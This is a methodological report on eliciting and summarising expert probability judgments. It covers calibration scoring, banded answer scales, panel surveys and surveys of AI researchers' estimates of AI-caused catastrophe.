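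Cooke, who invented the model, argues that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert's weight four times the second's. The combined forecast then gives tails a 32% chance, and the analyst scores it on the tail that was removed. The objection is sound, and it explains why later tests held back several questions at once. One of these tests covered every possible division of the questions in 62 studies, and its results favoured performance weights.

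The differences between experts that weighting relies on do seem to be real. Nane and Cooke shuffled answers among the experts in each of 49 studies to simulate panels whose experts were interchangeable. The expert with the most accurate median estimates in the real panel tended to do better than the top expert in the shuffled ones.

The cut-off may undo some of the benefit. In Calleo's simulated panels of eight experts, weights without a cut-off reduced the error on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Weights with the usual optimised cut-off reduced it little or not at all, because they gave nearly all the weight to one or two experts.

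All of the favourable evidence from real studies concerns quantities and, as Hanea and colleagues point out, none of it comes from the event probabilities that banded surveys collect. Even for quantities, many practitioners are unconvinced that experts should be weighted differently. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of studies in health economics, reports that researchers in most applications saw too little justification for doing so. Nobody has run a large randomised comparison of the main methods with real experts, so equal weights are the safer default for bands.

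### When one surprise affects many questions

In a study of ice sheets, Nane and Cooke looked at where each true value fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Some questions surprised nearly everyone, so an expert's score depended heavily on which questions the organiser had picked.

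Calleo's October 2026 paper examines a related problem with the Classical Model, which assumes that test questions are independent. But organisers often ask about the same quantity in several places or years. The political violence study, for example, asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. A worldwide surge could push all eight answers above an expert's ranges, and the model would count the expert's failure to foresee it as eight separate mistakes.

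In simulations with strongly related questions, the model should have given only about 5% of perfectly calibrated experts a score below 0.05, but it did so for 14% with 10 questions, 25% with 20 and 68% with 100. Adding questions made the problem worse because the 100 questions carried only as much information as 13 independent ones.

A simple correction replaces *N* in the statistic with the effective number of independent questions. Calleo estimates that the 21, 18 and 20 test questions in three real studies were equivalent to about 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. If Dana's 20 questions were equivalent to 11, her statistic would fall from 12.4 to 6.8 and her calibration score would rise from 0.006 to 0.08, so she would no longer fail at the 5% level.

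The effective number is uncertain because, when every answer comes out higher than an expert expected, the data can't show whether she is biased or the world had an unusual year. For the 21 questions on political violence, it ranged from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. The correction also didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations. Even if it halved the number of questions in every study, 52% of the 453 experts would still score below 0.05.

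The result weakens the evidence for performance weights. If related questions end up on both sides of a random split, an expert who happened to be right about one surge gets a high weight and then does well on the questions used to test that weight. Calleo recommends keeping related questions on the same side of the split.

Banded answers have the same problem. If *n* events are equally likely and each pair of outcomes has correlation *ρ*, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent events. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 30 events in the 60–80% band are equivalent to about eight independent ones. If the true rate is 60%, the chance that 12 or fewer happen then rises from 2% to roughly 15%, so that result is only weak evidence against the expert. Thirty questions about AI that all depend on how fast the technology improves could easily be this correlated.

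### From near events to a one-off catastrophe

O'Hagan notes that test questions always differ from the target questions in at least one way, because someone can find out the test answers. This difference may hardly matter for questions about a dam that engineers will inspect next month. Questions about human extinction are much less like any that an organiser can use as a test, because extinction would happen at most once and its causes may be new.

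Small probabilities are also very hard to test. An expert can pass on the "under 5%" band whether the events she puts there have a 4% chance or a 1 in a million chance. Letting experts give any number instead of a band doesn't solve the problem. To show with 95% confidence that the events an expert calls "1 in 1,000" happen less than 1% of the time, an organiser would need 299 independent questions on which none of the events happened. Even then, the true rate could be several times what she said.

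Questions about the near future provide some evidence about an expert's calibration on the distant future. If she is badly overconfident about next year, we have little reason to expect better about 2100, when she has less to go on. Organisers can also ask about events one month, one year and five years away. If 85% of the events rated "80–95%" happen at one month but only 60% at five years, calibration may be even worse over longer periods. Steady results up to five years would be encouraging, but a catastrophe could depend on developments that none of the test questions covered.

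Weighting experts on a catastrophe by their results on near questions is riskier than reporting those results. Suppose Dana gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and Erik gives it 1%. The combined estimate is 10.5% with equal weights but 1.4% with the Classical Model's weights. If the 20 test questions counted as only 11 independent ones, Dana's weight would rise from 2% to 17% and the estimate to about 4%. The estimate would therefore depend heavily on Dana's four extra misses on quantities unrelated to the catastrophe, and on a guess about how closely those quantities were related to each other.

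### What a failed or passed check justifies

Suppose an expert gives 30 events a probability of "60–80%" and 12 of them happen. The organiser can publish that result beside her other answers, show it to her as feedback, and read her "60–80%" as closer to 40% on similar questions over similar periods. This correction is rough, because a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 23% to 59% even if the events were independent.

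If she fails the check, her estimate for a catastrophe may be too high or too low, depending on how she failed. It may be too high if dramatic changes she expected never came, and too low if events she had rated "under 5%" kept happening. Like the second rain forecaster, she may still be good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, so the organiser shouldn't discard her answers just because she failed.

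If an expert passes a check with enough questions, it is reasonable to take her bands at face value on similar questions. With only ten events in the 60–80% band, an expert would still pass about five times in six even if the events she put there actually happened 40% of the time. For estimates of a catastrophe's probability, passing on many varied questions is a reason to take an expert's reasoning more seriously than that of someone who failed. But if two experts both passed and one says 2% while the other says 10%, the check can't show whose estimate is closer to the truth.

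## Summarising banded answers and following them over time

Once experts have ticked their bands, the organiser has to summarise the answers and may want to repeat the survey later to see whether opinion has changed. Both tasks are difficult because a band gives only the limits of each person's estimate. Suppose 100 experts use the example scale to give the probability of a catastrophe.

| Band | Experts | Running total |
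|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 40 | 40 |
| 5–20% | 25 | 65 |
| 20–40% | 15 | 80 |
| 40–60% | 10 | 90 |
| 60–80% | 5 | 95 |
| 80–95% | 3 | 98 |
| Above 95% | 2 | 100 |

### The mean, its bounds and the median

Midpoint coding gives a mean of

(40 × 2.5% + 25 × 12.5% + 15 × 30% + 10 × 50% + 5 × 70% + 3 × 87.5% + 2 × 97.5%) / 100 = 21.7%

This figure is less exact than it looks. Without further assumptions, the bands show only that the mean lies between about 15.6%, if every expert's estimate is at the bottom of their band, and about 27.9%, if every estimate is at the top.

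Recruiting more experts doesn't narrow these bounds. With 100 experts, the usual 95% margin for sampling error is about 5 points either way. With 10,000 experts and the same pattern of answers, that margin would shrink to half a point, but the bounds would still be 12 points apart.

*Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009) describes the same choice for outcome ranges. Analysts can assume that a forecaster's probability is spread evenly within each range, or assume nothing and calculate bounds. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the assumption makes little difference because most of the inflation ranges are only one percentage point wide. The bands on the example scale are up to 20 points wide, so an organiser who publishes a mean should publish its bounds too.

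The median is the estimate in the middle when all the answers are in order. The running total passes 50 in the second band, so the median must lie between 5% and 20%. For a single figure, an analyst can assume that the 25 experts in that band are spread evenly across it. Ten of them are needed to get from 40 to 50, which gives an interpolated median of

5% + (10/25) × 15% = 11%

If most of those 25 experts were thinking of a round 10%, the true median would be 10%.

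The mean is almost twice the median because the 20 experts who ticked a band above 40% contribute 60% of the mean. Either figure alone gives a reader a poor idea of the group. A mean of 30% could come from 100 people who all ticked 20–40%, or from 71 who ticked "under 5%" and 29 who ticked "above 95%". The organiser should therefore always publish the counts for each band. These counts also give some exact results, for example that 35 of the 100 experts put the risk at 20% or higher.

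### Fitting a curve to the counts

Another way to summarise the answers is to fit a smooth curve to them. The analyst chooses a family of curves that run from 0% to 100%, such as the beta distribution, and works out what share of answers each curve would put in each band. The best-fitting curve is the one with the highest value of

Σ *n* ln(share)

where *n* is the number of experts who ticked the band. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York fits beta distributions to the outcome ranges in its household survey, as Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations*, explain. In that survey each curve describes one person's uncertainty, whereas here a single curve describes how 100 experts differ.

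The table compares a beta distribution with a normal curve (a bell shape) drawn on a log-odds scale. The two fit the example almost equally well.

| Result | Beta distribution | Normal curve in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | About 21% | About 21% |
| Median | Roughly 9% | Roughly 9% |
| Experts below 1% | About 24 | About 17 |
| Experts below 0.1% | About 11 | About 3 |

Both medians are lower than the interpolated 11% because the curves put more of the answers in the 5–20% band near its lower edge. That is plausible, since "under 5%" was the most popular band. But the curves give very different estimates of how many experts think the risk is tiny, and the counts can't show which estimate is closer because all of those experts ticked the same box. Fitting a curve is a reasonable way to smooth the middle of the scale, but it can't recover differences inside the lowest band.

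### Why log-odds depend on the lowest band

Analysts who combine forecasts sometimes average the log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. This gives more influence to very small probabilities, which hardly affect an ordinary mean. The method can be sensible when experts are free to give any number, but with banded answers the analyst has to invent a value for everyone who ticked "under 5%", and the result depends heavily on that value.

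| Value assumed for "under 5%" | Ordinary mean | Average of log-odds, as a probability | Interpolated median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11% |
| 1% | 21.1% | 9.3% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 20.7% | 3.9% | 11% |
| 0.001% | 20.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

All four rows describe the same 100 answers. The ordinary mean falls by only one point, but the log-odds average falls by a factor of about 20. If the analyst recorded just one answer as exactly 0%, the log-odds average would be zero, whatever the other 99 experts thought. Analysts should therefore not average log-odds from a scale with a wide lowest band unless they have also asked the people in that band for a number.

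### The same people or a new sample

An organiser can measure change by questioning the same people each time (a panel) or by drawing a new sample for each survey (a repeated cross-section). The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses the first design, while AI Impacts' successive surveys of AI researchers are closer to the second.

A panel measures change more precisely because each person serves as their own comparison. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, and each survey has 100 respondents. With two separate samples, the standard error of the change in the mean is

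25 × √(2/100) = 3.5 points

If the same people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 3.5 × √(1 − 0.8) = 1.6 points. A 5-point rise would then be clear evidence of change in the panel, but it could easily be due to chance in separate samples. Separate samples would need 500 people in each survey to match the panel's precision.

A panel also shows which experts changed their estimates. If the average stays at 20%, you can't tell from cross-sectional surveys whether nobody changed their mind or half went up and half went down.

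### Dropout

A panel's advantages depend on people staying in it. Suppose 20 of the 40 experts who ticked "under 5%" lose interest and skip the second survey, while the other 80 experts repeat their answers. Although nobody has changed their mind, the midpoint mean rises from 21.7% to 26.5% and the interpolated median from 11% to 17%.

Engelberg and colleagues found that turnover was high even among professional forecasters. From 1992 to 2006, an average of 34 people answered each quarterly round of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. A year later, about 25 of them answered again, along with about ten people who had not answered the year before. In 2004, the survey's staff considered following a group who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but nobody had answered them all.

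Turnover among forecasters matters more because they are not interchangeable. People who expected high inflation in one survey tended to expect it again, with a correlation of 0.48 between their median forecasts one year apart. Their uncertainty was even more persistent, with a correlation of 0.59 after one year and 0.55 after four.

In early 2008, the Philadelphia Fed announced that forecasters had cut their prediction for current growth from 2.2% to 0.7%. Fifty people had answered the new survey and 48 the previous one, but only 42 had answered both. Engelberg and colleagues point out that the six who left could have been optimists and the eight who joined pessimists. This change in who answered seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, but readers of the announcement couldn't check whether it did.

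They advise following individuals or, failing that, comparing averages only among people who answered both surveys. This removes the false rise in the example, because the 80 experts who stayed also had a mean of 26.5% in the first survey. It doesn't show what the missing 20 now believe. In the second survey, 35 of the 80 put the risk at 20% or higher, so the number in the original group of 100 who now hold that view could be anywhere from 35 to 55.

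### What people learn from being asked

People may also change their answers because they have taken part before. A survey question can prompt them to read about the subject or pay more attention to the news. Kim and Binder studied this in the New York Fed's survey, which questions about 1,300 people a month, about 150 of them new, and keeps each person for up to twelve months.

By their twelfth interview, people's forecasts of inflation over the next year were 2.6 percentage points lower than in their first, and 34% less uncertain. Most of the fall came in the first two months. Kim and Binder compared each person with their own earlier answers and allowed for changes over time that affected everyone. The effects were similar among people who completed all twelve interviews and those who completed fewer than six, so dropout is unlikely to explain the result.

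The difference was especially large in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, when new respondents expected inflation of 11.5% on average and people who had answered before expected 2.4%. An organiser who happened to recruit more new people that month would have reported a sharp rise in expected inflation.

Households usually expect too much inflation, so the lower forecasts of repeat respondents were more accurate. Whether learning is a problem depends on what the survey is for. *What's happening with inflation expectations* (2025) argues that analysts should discard the answers people give after their first interview, because those answers no longer represent the public. That makes sense for a survey of what households believe, but an organiser who wants the best available judgment about a risk may prefer people who have had time to study it.

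Experts probably learn less from being asked than households do. Kim and Binder found smaller effects among more educated people, and on questions about people's own earnings, which respondents already followed closely. The effects also tended to be smaller when more time passed between interviews. But an AI researcher who has never thought about extinction could change her answer a lot after first being asked about it. The simplest way to check for this effect is to add some new people in every round and compare their answers with the existing panel's.

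The New York survey also suggests that the answer format can hide learning. When Kim and Binder used the outcome ranges instead of people's single-figure forecasts, repeat respondents averaged only about half a point lower than new respondents. They suggest that people had already used the ranges as a clue in their first interview, much as respondents did in the television experiment. Almost a third of new respondents gave a single figure outside −12% to 12%, while most of the ranges lie between those limits.

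### Movement that bands hide or create

Even if the same people answer the same question, bands can give a misleading picture of how much they have moved.

| First belief | Second belief | Real change | Change after midpoint coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 19% | 13 points | None |
| 19% | 21% | 2 points | 17.5 points |
| 41% | 59% | 18 points | None |
| 59% | 61% | 2 points | 20 points |
| 0.001% | 4% | 4,000-fold | None |

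These errors partly cancel out in a large group. If beliefs are spread evenly across equal bands and everyone's estimate rises by 2 points, a few people will cross an edge and appear to jump a long way, and the rest will appear not to move. The average recorded change will be about 2 points. But people prefer round numbers, so their estimates tend to cluster instead of spreading evenly. If 30 experts all move from 10% to 15%, none crosses an edge on the example scale, and the survey records no change.

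People also change their answers slightly without new information. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) cites experiments in which people gave different probabilities when they judged the same event more than once. Their answers varied more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

How often this produces a false change of band depends on where the expert's belief lies. Suppose her answers vary randomly around her belief with a standard deviation of 3 points. The chance that two of her answers will fall in different bands is about 3% if her belief is 12%, but 47% if it is 19%.

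An organiser can measure how much answers vary at random by asking some people the same question again two weeks later, when they have probably forgotten their exact answer but the evidence has hardly changed. If 15% of them tick a different band, then 18% doing so in a survey a year later is weak evidence that people have changed their minds. The direction of the changes is more informative, because random variation should move roughly as many people up as down, unless many of them started near the same edge of their band.

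The wording has to stay the same too. If an organiser changes "human extinction" to "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", the average may rise only because the question is broader. If the wording has to change, the organiser can measure the effect by randomly assigning respondents to the old or new wording for one round, as with a test of two scales.

### When the deadline gets closer

A question with a fixed deadline changes even if its wording doesn't. Suppose an expert is asked at the start of 2027 for the probability of a major dam failure before the start of 2031. She thinks the risk is the same every year and gives 10%. If *h* is the yearly risk, the chance of at least one failure in *t* years is

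1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*

For this to equal 10% over four years, *h* must be about 2.6%. The table shows the probabilities she should give in later years if no dam has failed and she still thinks the yearly risk is the same.

| Start of year | Years left | Her probability | Band | Recorded midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4 | 10% | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 2028 | 3 | 7.6% | 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 2029 | 2 | 5.1% | 5–20% | 12.5% |
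| 2030 | 1 | 2.6% | Under 5% | 2.5% |

Her probability almost halves in two years, though she has not changed her mind about how dangerous the dams are. The bands show no change over those two years, then a drop of 10 points in the third.

It may seem that she should have given a lower answer at the start, since she could see that her estimate would probably fall. But in 2027 she also thought there was a 5.1% chance that a dam would fail within two years, which would have sent her probability to 100%. The average of the two possibilities is

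94.9% × 5.1% + 5.1% × 100% = 10%

which is the answer she gave. A long, steady fall is therefore what we should expect from a sensible forecaster when nothing happens.

An expert can change her mind about the yearly risk without changing her answer. If she says 10% with four years left and still says 10% with two years left, her implied yearly risk has risen from 2.6% to 5.1%. Analysts can calculate this when experts give their own numbers, but a band is usually too wide. With two years left, a tick in the 5–20% band could mean a yearly risk anywhere from 2.5% to 10.6%.

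The effect is much smaller when the deadline is far away. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% probability of a catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 would fall only to 8.7% by 2036. Constant risk is also a poor assumption for many technologies. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only after 2040 has no reason to lower her estimate for 2100 because the 2030s passed safely. Organisers can separate the passage of time from a change of mind by asking about both a fixed date and a rolling period, such as "within the next four years". If the yearly risk is constant, the answer to the rolling question stays the same.

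### A public talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares report banded answers collected before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. The respondents were members of the public who chose to attend, not a sample of AI researchers. About half worked outside universities, 15% were retired, and ten described their knowledge of the arguments about AI risk as "expert level".

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction, the subject of a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. About 180 people attended. Of the 129 who completed the first survey, 89 could be matched with a response to the second.

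The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of the 89 matched people, 54 (61%) ticked the same band both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. If upward and downward moves were equally likely, the chance of at least 29 of the 35 moves being upward would be less than 1 in 10,000.

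| Knowledge of the arguments before the talk | People | Moved up | Same band | Moved down | Mean change after midpoint coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| All, including one person with none | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

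The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. The mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer, so it would move up a whole band if the number of people above 60% rose from 44 to 45. The 20-point rise in the median is much larger than the typical person's change, since most people stayed in the same band.

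Kestin and Soares warn that their seven bands limit which changes they could detect. They note that a move of one band could mean 5 points near the ends of the scale or 20 points in the middle. The possible range is wider, because someone who moves from 20–40% to 40–60% could have changed their estimate by 2 points (from 39% to 41%) or by 38 (from 21% to 59%). Some of the 54 people who ticked the same band each time may also have moved by up to 20 points.

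Matching each person's answers avoids the problem of different people answering each survey. The direction of the change is clear, but its cause is less clear. People who have just heard an argument may feel pressure to agree with it, though the survey was anonymous. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to show whether the change lasted. The drop among the self-described experts comes from only two people.

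Even before the talk, the audience's answers were also far higher than AI researchers'. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered a similar question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Midpoint coding can shift a mean on this scale by at most 10 points, so it can't account for the 34-point gap. Kestin and Soares suggest several other reasons, including who chose to attend, the added words about unimpeded development and more than two years of progress in AI. Because all of these differ at once, the gap is almost no evidence of how opinion has changed since 2023.

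### Frequent, small updates

Bands are particularly bad at recording the changes that good forecasters make. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who worked alone in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments and could revise their forecasts at any time. They measured each person's habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so that luck on a single question could not link the two.

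The average person made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 points at a time. The researchers split people at the median by how often they updated, and again by the size of their updates. The table gives Brier scores on a 0-to-1 scale, so they are half the published values.

| Updating habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.146 |
| Large and frequent | 0.187 |
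| Small and infrequent | 0.197 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.216 |

People who made small, frequent updates had the best calibration and resolution. The two habits seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates had less to correct because their first forecasts were better. Frequent updaters started no better than anyone else but improved as news arrived. People who re-entered the same number more often were slightly less accurate.

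Small updates are mainly a sign of a good forecaster, and holding back in response to new evidence won't turn someone into one. When Atanasov and colleagues shrank every update by up to 30% and recalculated the scores, accuracy fell by as much as 4%. Making the updates 20–30% larger improved accuracy by only 0.3%.

On average, superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question and changed their probability by 11 points at a time. If a person's belief is equally likely to be anywhere in a 20-point band, an 11-point change moves it into another band only 55% of the time, and a 5-point change 25% of the time. An organiser who collects bands will therefore miss many of the updates that could help identify the best forecasters.

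People's updating habits are very stable across questions. When the questions were split into two halves, the correlation between a person's results on each half was 0.98 for how often they updated, 0.79 for how far they moved and 0.75 for their accuracy. An organiser could therefore learn about a new panel's habits before many outcomes are known. These correlations are between different questions, so they don't show how closely a person would repeat an answer to the same one. Half of the tournament questions closed within 81 days, whereas useful news on a question about 2100 may be so rare that frequent updates mostly reflect changes of mood.

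### A protocol for a tracked survey

The following plan would suit a yearly survey of about 200 experts on the probability of a catastrophe.

1. **Write the question once.** Fix the wording, the band edges and the deadline before the first round. Ask about a fixed date and about a rolling period of the same initial length.
2. **Collect a number as well as a band.** After each expert ticks a band, ask for a best estimate within it. This makes movement inside the bands visible and removes the need to invent a value for "under 5%".
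3. **Measure ordinary variation.** Two weeks after the first round, ask a random 50 experts again. Record how many change band and how far their numbers move.
4. **Add new people every year.** Invite about 50 new experts chosen in the same way as the original group, and report their answers separately. If they differ from the panel's, taking part may have changed the panel's views, or the people who stayed may be unusual.
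5. **Ask before showing the old answer.** Let each expert answer afresh, then show her last year's answer and ask why it differs. Useful options are "new evidence", "less time left", "I thought about it more" and "I don't think my view has changed". Keep the answer she gave before seeing the old one.
6. **Compare like with like.** Report the changes among people who answered both rounds, and show how those who dropped out had answered the year before.
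7. **Publish the counts first.** Give the number of experts in each band in both years, then the median, then the mean with its bounds. Add how many moved up, stayed in the same band and moved down.
8. **Decide in advance what counts as a change.** If 40 people change band, at least 27 of them need to move in the same direction before the imbalance is statistically significant at the 5% level. Check the result against the experts' numbers, since a group that started near an edge can cross it with a very small change.
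9. **Overlap any new version.** If the wording or bands have to change, give the old and new versions to random halves of the group for one round, and publish both results.

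## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe

The best-known surveys of AI researchers draw a new sample each time rather than follow a panel like the one in that protocol. They let respondents enter any probability.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. The organisers write to everyone they can contact who has recently published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences for the first two surveys and five conferences and a journal for the last two. Most respondents are therefore ordinary AI researchers, not specialists in AI risk. In 2023, only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

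For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, offered them $50 and sent many reminders. 15% took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Before the survey, the organisers asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought each question meant. In their published account of the method, the organisers don't mention any practice in giving probabilities or any test questions.

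The 2016 survey asked researchers to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, but the survey did not ask directly about extinction.

In 2022, the organisers kept that question and added a direct one. It asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". By 2023 it had three versions:

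- The general version asked about future AI advances, with no deadline.
- The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year version was the same as the general one, but added "within the next 100 years".

Each person saw one version, chosen at random. In 2023, about half saw the general version and a quarter saw each of the others. The table gives the median answers.

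| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" impact, one of five | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| General version | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Control version | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| 100-year version | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

The answers varied widely around the medians. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers to the general version in 2023 had a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

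The control version had a higher median than the general one. It describes only some of the ways that AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a consistent person would never give it a higher probability. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, or some people may have read the question as asking what would happen if humans did lose control. The gap may also be smaller than it looks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to such outcomes, depending on the question. The 51.4% must belong to the control version, because no other version had a median as high as 10%. If slightly fewer people had answered 10% or more, its median would have been 5% too.

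AI Impacts published the results of the December 2024 survey in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people and 2,052 (10%) replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. The general version now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Of the 1,489 people who gave an answer across all three versions, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The writer Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less.

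### Did researchers become more worried?

The general version's median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If, as in 2023, half of the respondents (1,489 in total) saw the general version and their answers varied by the same amount, the standard error of that 2.1-point rise is about 1.1 points, which makes the rise borderline statistically significant.

The median exaggerates the change because so many people answer either 5% or 10%. The share answering 10% or more only has to pass 50% for the median to move from 5% to 10%. That share was between 37.8% and 50% in 2023, so it could have risen by less than one percentage point or by more than ten.

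Even a real rise in the average answer would not show that individual researchers had changed their minds. The two surveys had different samples, and the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, so less worried people may have stopped replying. The venues were the same, so some researchers must have been invited to both surveys. The organisers could check whether individuals changed their minds by comparing the answers of people who replied twice.

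Comparisons with the earlier surveys are even weaker, because the organisers expanded from two venues to six in 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the wording stayed much the same, however. In every survey since 2016, the median respondent has put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or 10%, and there is no sign that this figure has fallen.

The median risk did not change between 2022 and 2023, which is a little surprising because expectations about the technology changed a lot. According to Portfolio, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2059 to 2047. It then moved to 2042 in the 2024 survey. The 2024 answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they can't reflect researchers' reactions to events in 2025 or 2026.

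### What bands would have done to these answers

Every median in the series is exactly 5% or 10%, and the 2024 quartiles are round numbers too, which is what we would expect from heaping. When AI Impacts tested whether people who dropped out could have changed the 2023 results, it found that the 45th percentile of the three versions combined was 5%, the same as the median. Everyone between those two points must have typed exactly 5%. That is at least one respondent in 20, or roughly 130 people, and the total who did so is probably much larger.

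The median answer to the general version of the question in 2023 was 5%. That is the boundary between two bands on the example scale, so midpoint coding could have recorded it as either 2.5% or 12.5%.

To see how much this could matter, we can use 100 invented answers with the same quartiles, mean (18.2%), and shares at or above 10% and 25% as the published results for 2024.

| Answer | People | Answer | People |
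|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 25% | 4 |
| 1% | 14 | 30% | 5 |
| 2% | 5 | 50% | 9 |
| 5% | 18 | 70% | 3 |
| 10% | 13 | 80% | 2 |
| 15% | 3 | 90% | 2 |
| 20% | 9 | 100% | 1 |

The next table sorts the answers into the example scale twice, once with all answers that fall on an edge in the higher band and once with all of them in the lower band.

| Band | Edge answers go up | Edge answers go down |
|---|---|---|
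| Under 5% | 31 | 49 |
| 5–20% | 34 | 25 |
| 20–40% | 18 | 9 |
| 40–60% | 9 | 9 |
| 60–80% | 3 | 5 |
| 80–95% | 4 | 2 |
| Above 95% | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean from midpoints** | **21.5%** | **17.8%** |
| **Interpolated median** | **13.4%** | **5.6%** |

The two means differ by 3.7 points, which is more than the rise in the mean between 2023 and 2024. The medians differ by a factor of more than two, even though the respondents' beliefs are the same. Real respondents would split between the bands, so the error would usually be smaller, but an analyst would not know how they had split. Putting the band edges at numbers that respondents give less often would remove most of the problem.

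The 31 people in the invented data who answered 0%, 1% or 2% would all have ticked "under 5%". A free numeric response distinguishes these answers, but it can't show whether someone who typed 0% meant impossible or 1 in 10,000.

The heap of answers at 50% affects the mean more than it affects anything else. In the invented data, the nine people who answered 50% contribute a quarter of the mean. If all nine had meant "I don't know" and the analyst left them out, the mean would fall from 18.2% to 15.0%.

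### Smaller and older surveys

Before AI Impacts began, Müller and Bostrom put similar questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, including people at AI conferences and the 100 most-cited authors in the field (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). About 170 people replied, 31% of those invited. They divided 100% among five possible outcomes of machine intelligence that could match people in most jobs. The worst outcome, an existential catastrophe, got 18% on average across all groups but 8% among the most-cited authors. An even split would have given each outcome 20%, so partition dependence may have raised both figures.

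Two surveys in 2021 polled people who worked on the risks of AI. For one of them, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20%. It was 30% when he gave the cause as AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

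These medians are several times higher than those of the AI Impacts surveys, but the two sets of questions measure different things, because humanity could survive and keep control of its affairs in a future that is still much worse than it might have been. The respondents also differed, since people who think the risk is high are more likely to choose a career in reducing it. These respondents may know the arguments better than other researchers do, but the survey can't separate the effect of their knowledge from the effect of the views that led them into the field.

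Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to judge how likely it was that each of several scenarios had led to it. The scenarios included a takeover by a superintelligent system, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Respondents as a group did not clearly favour any one scenario. That may reflect real disagreement, but partition dependence also produces an even spread. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't measure how likely one is.

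In November 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper asked about the chance that advanced AI would, before 2050, cause human extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The highest estimates, from 60% to 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology. Some respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and others said too little was known to give an estimate.

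Three very high answers out of 50 are not unusual. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about one person in 20 gave 70% or more to the general version of the question, which had no deadline. Colleagues in one department may also have influenced each other, so their three answers are weaker evidence than three from separate universities.

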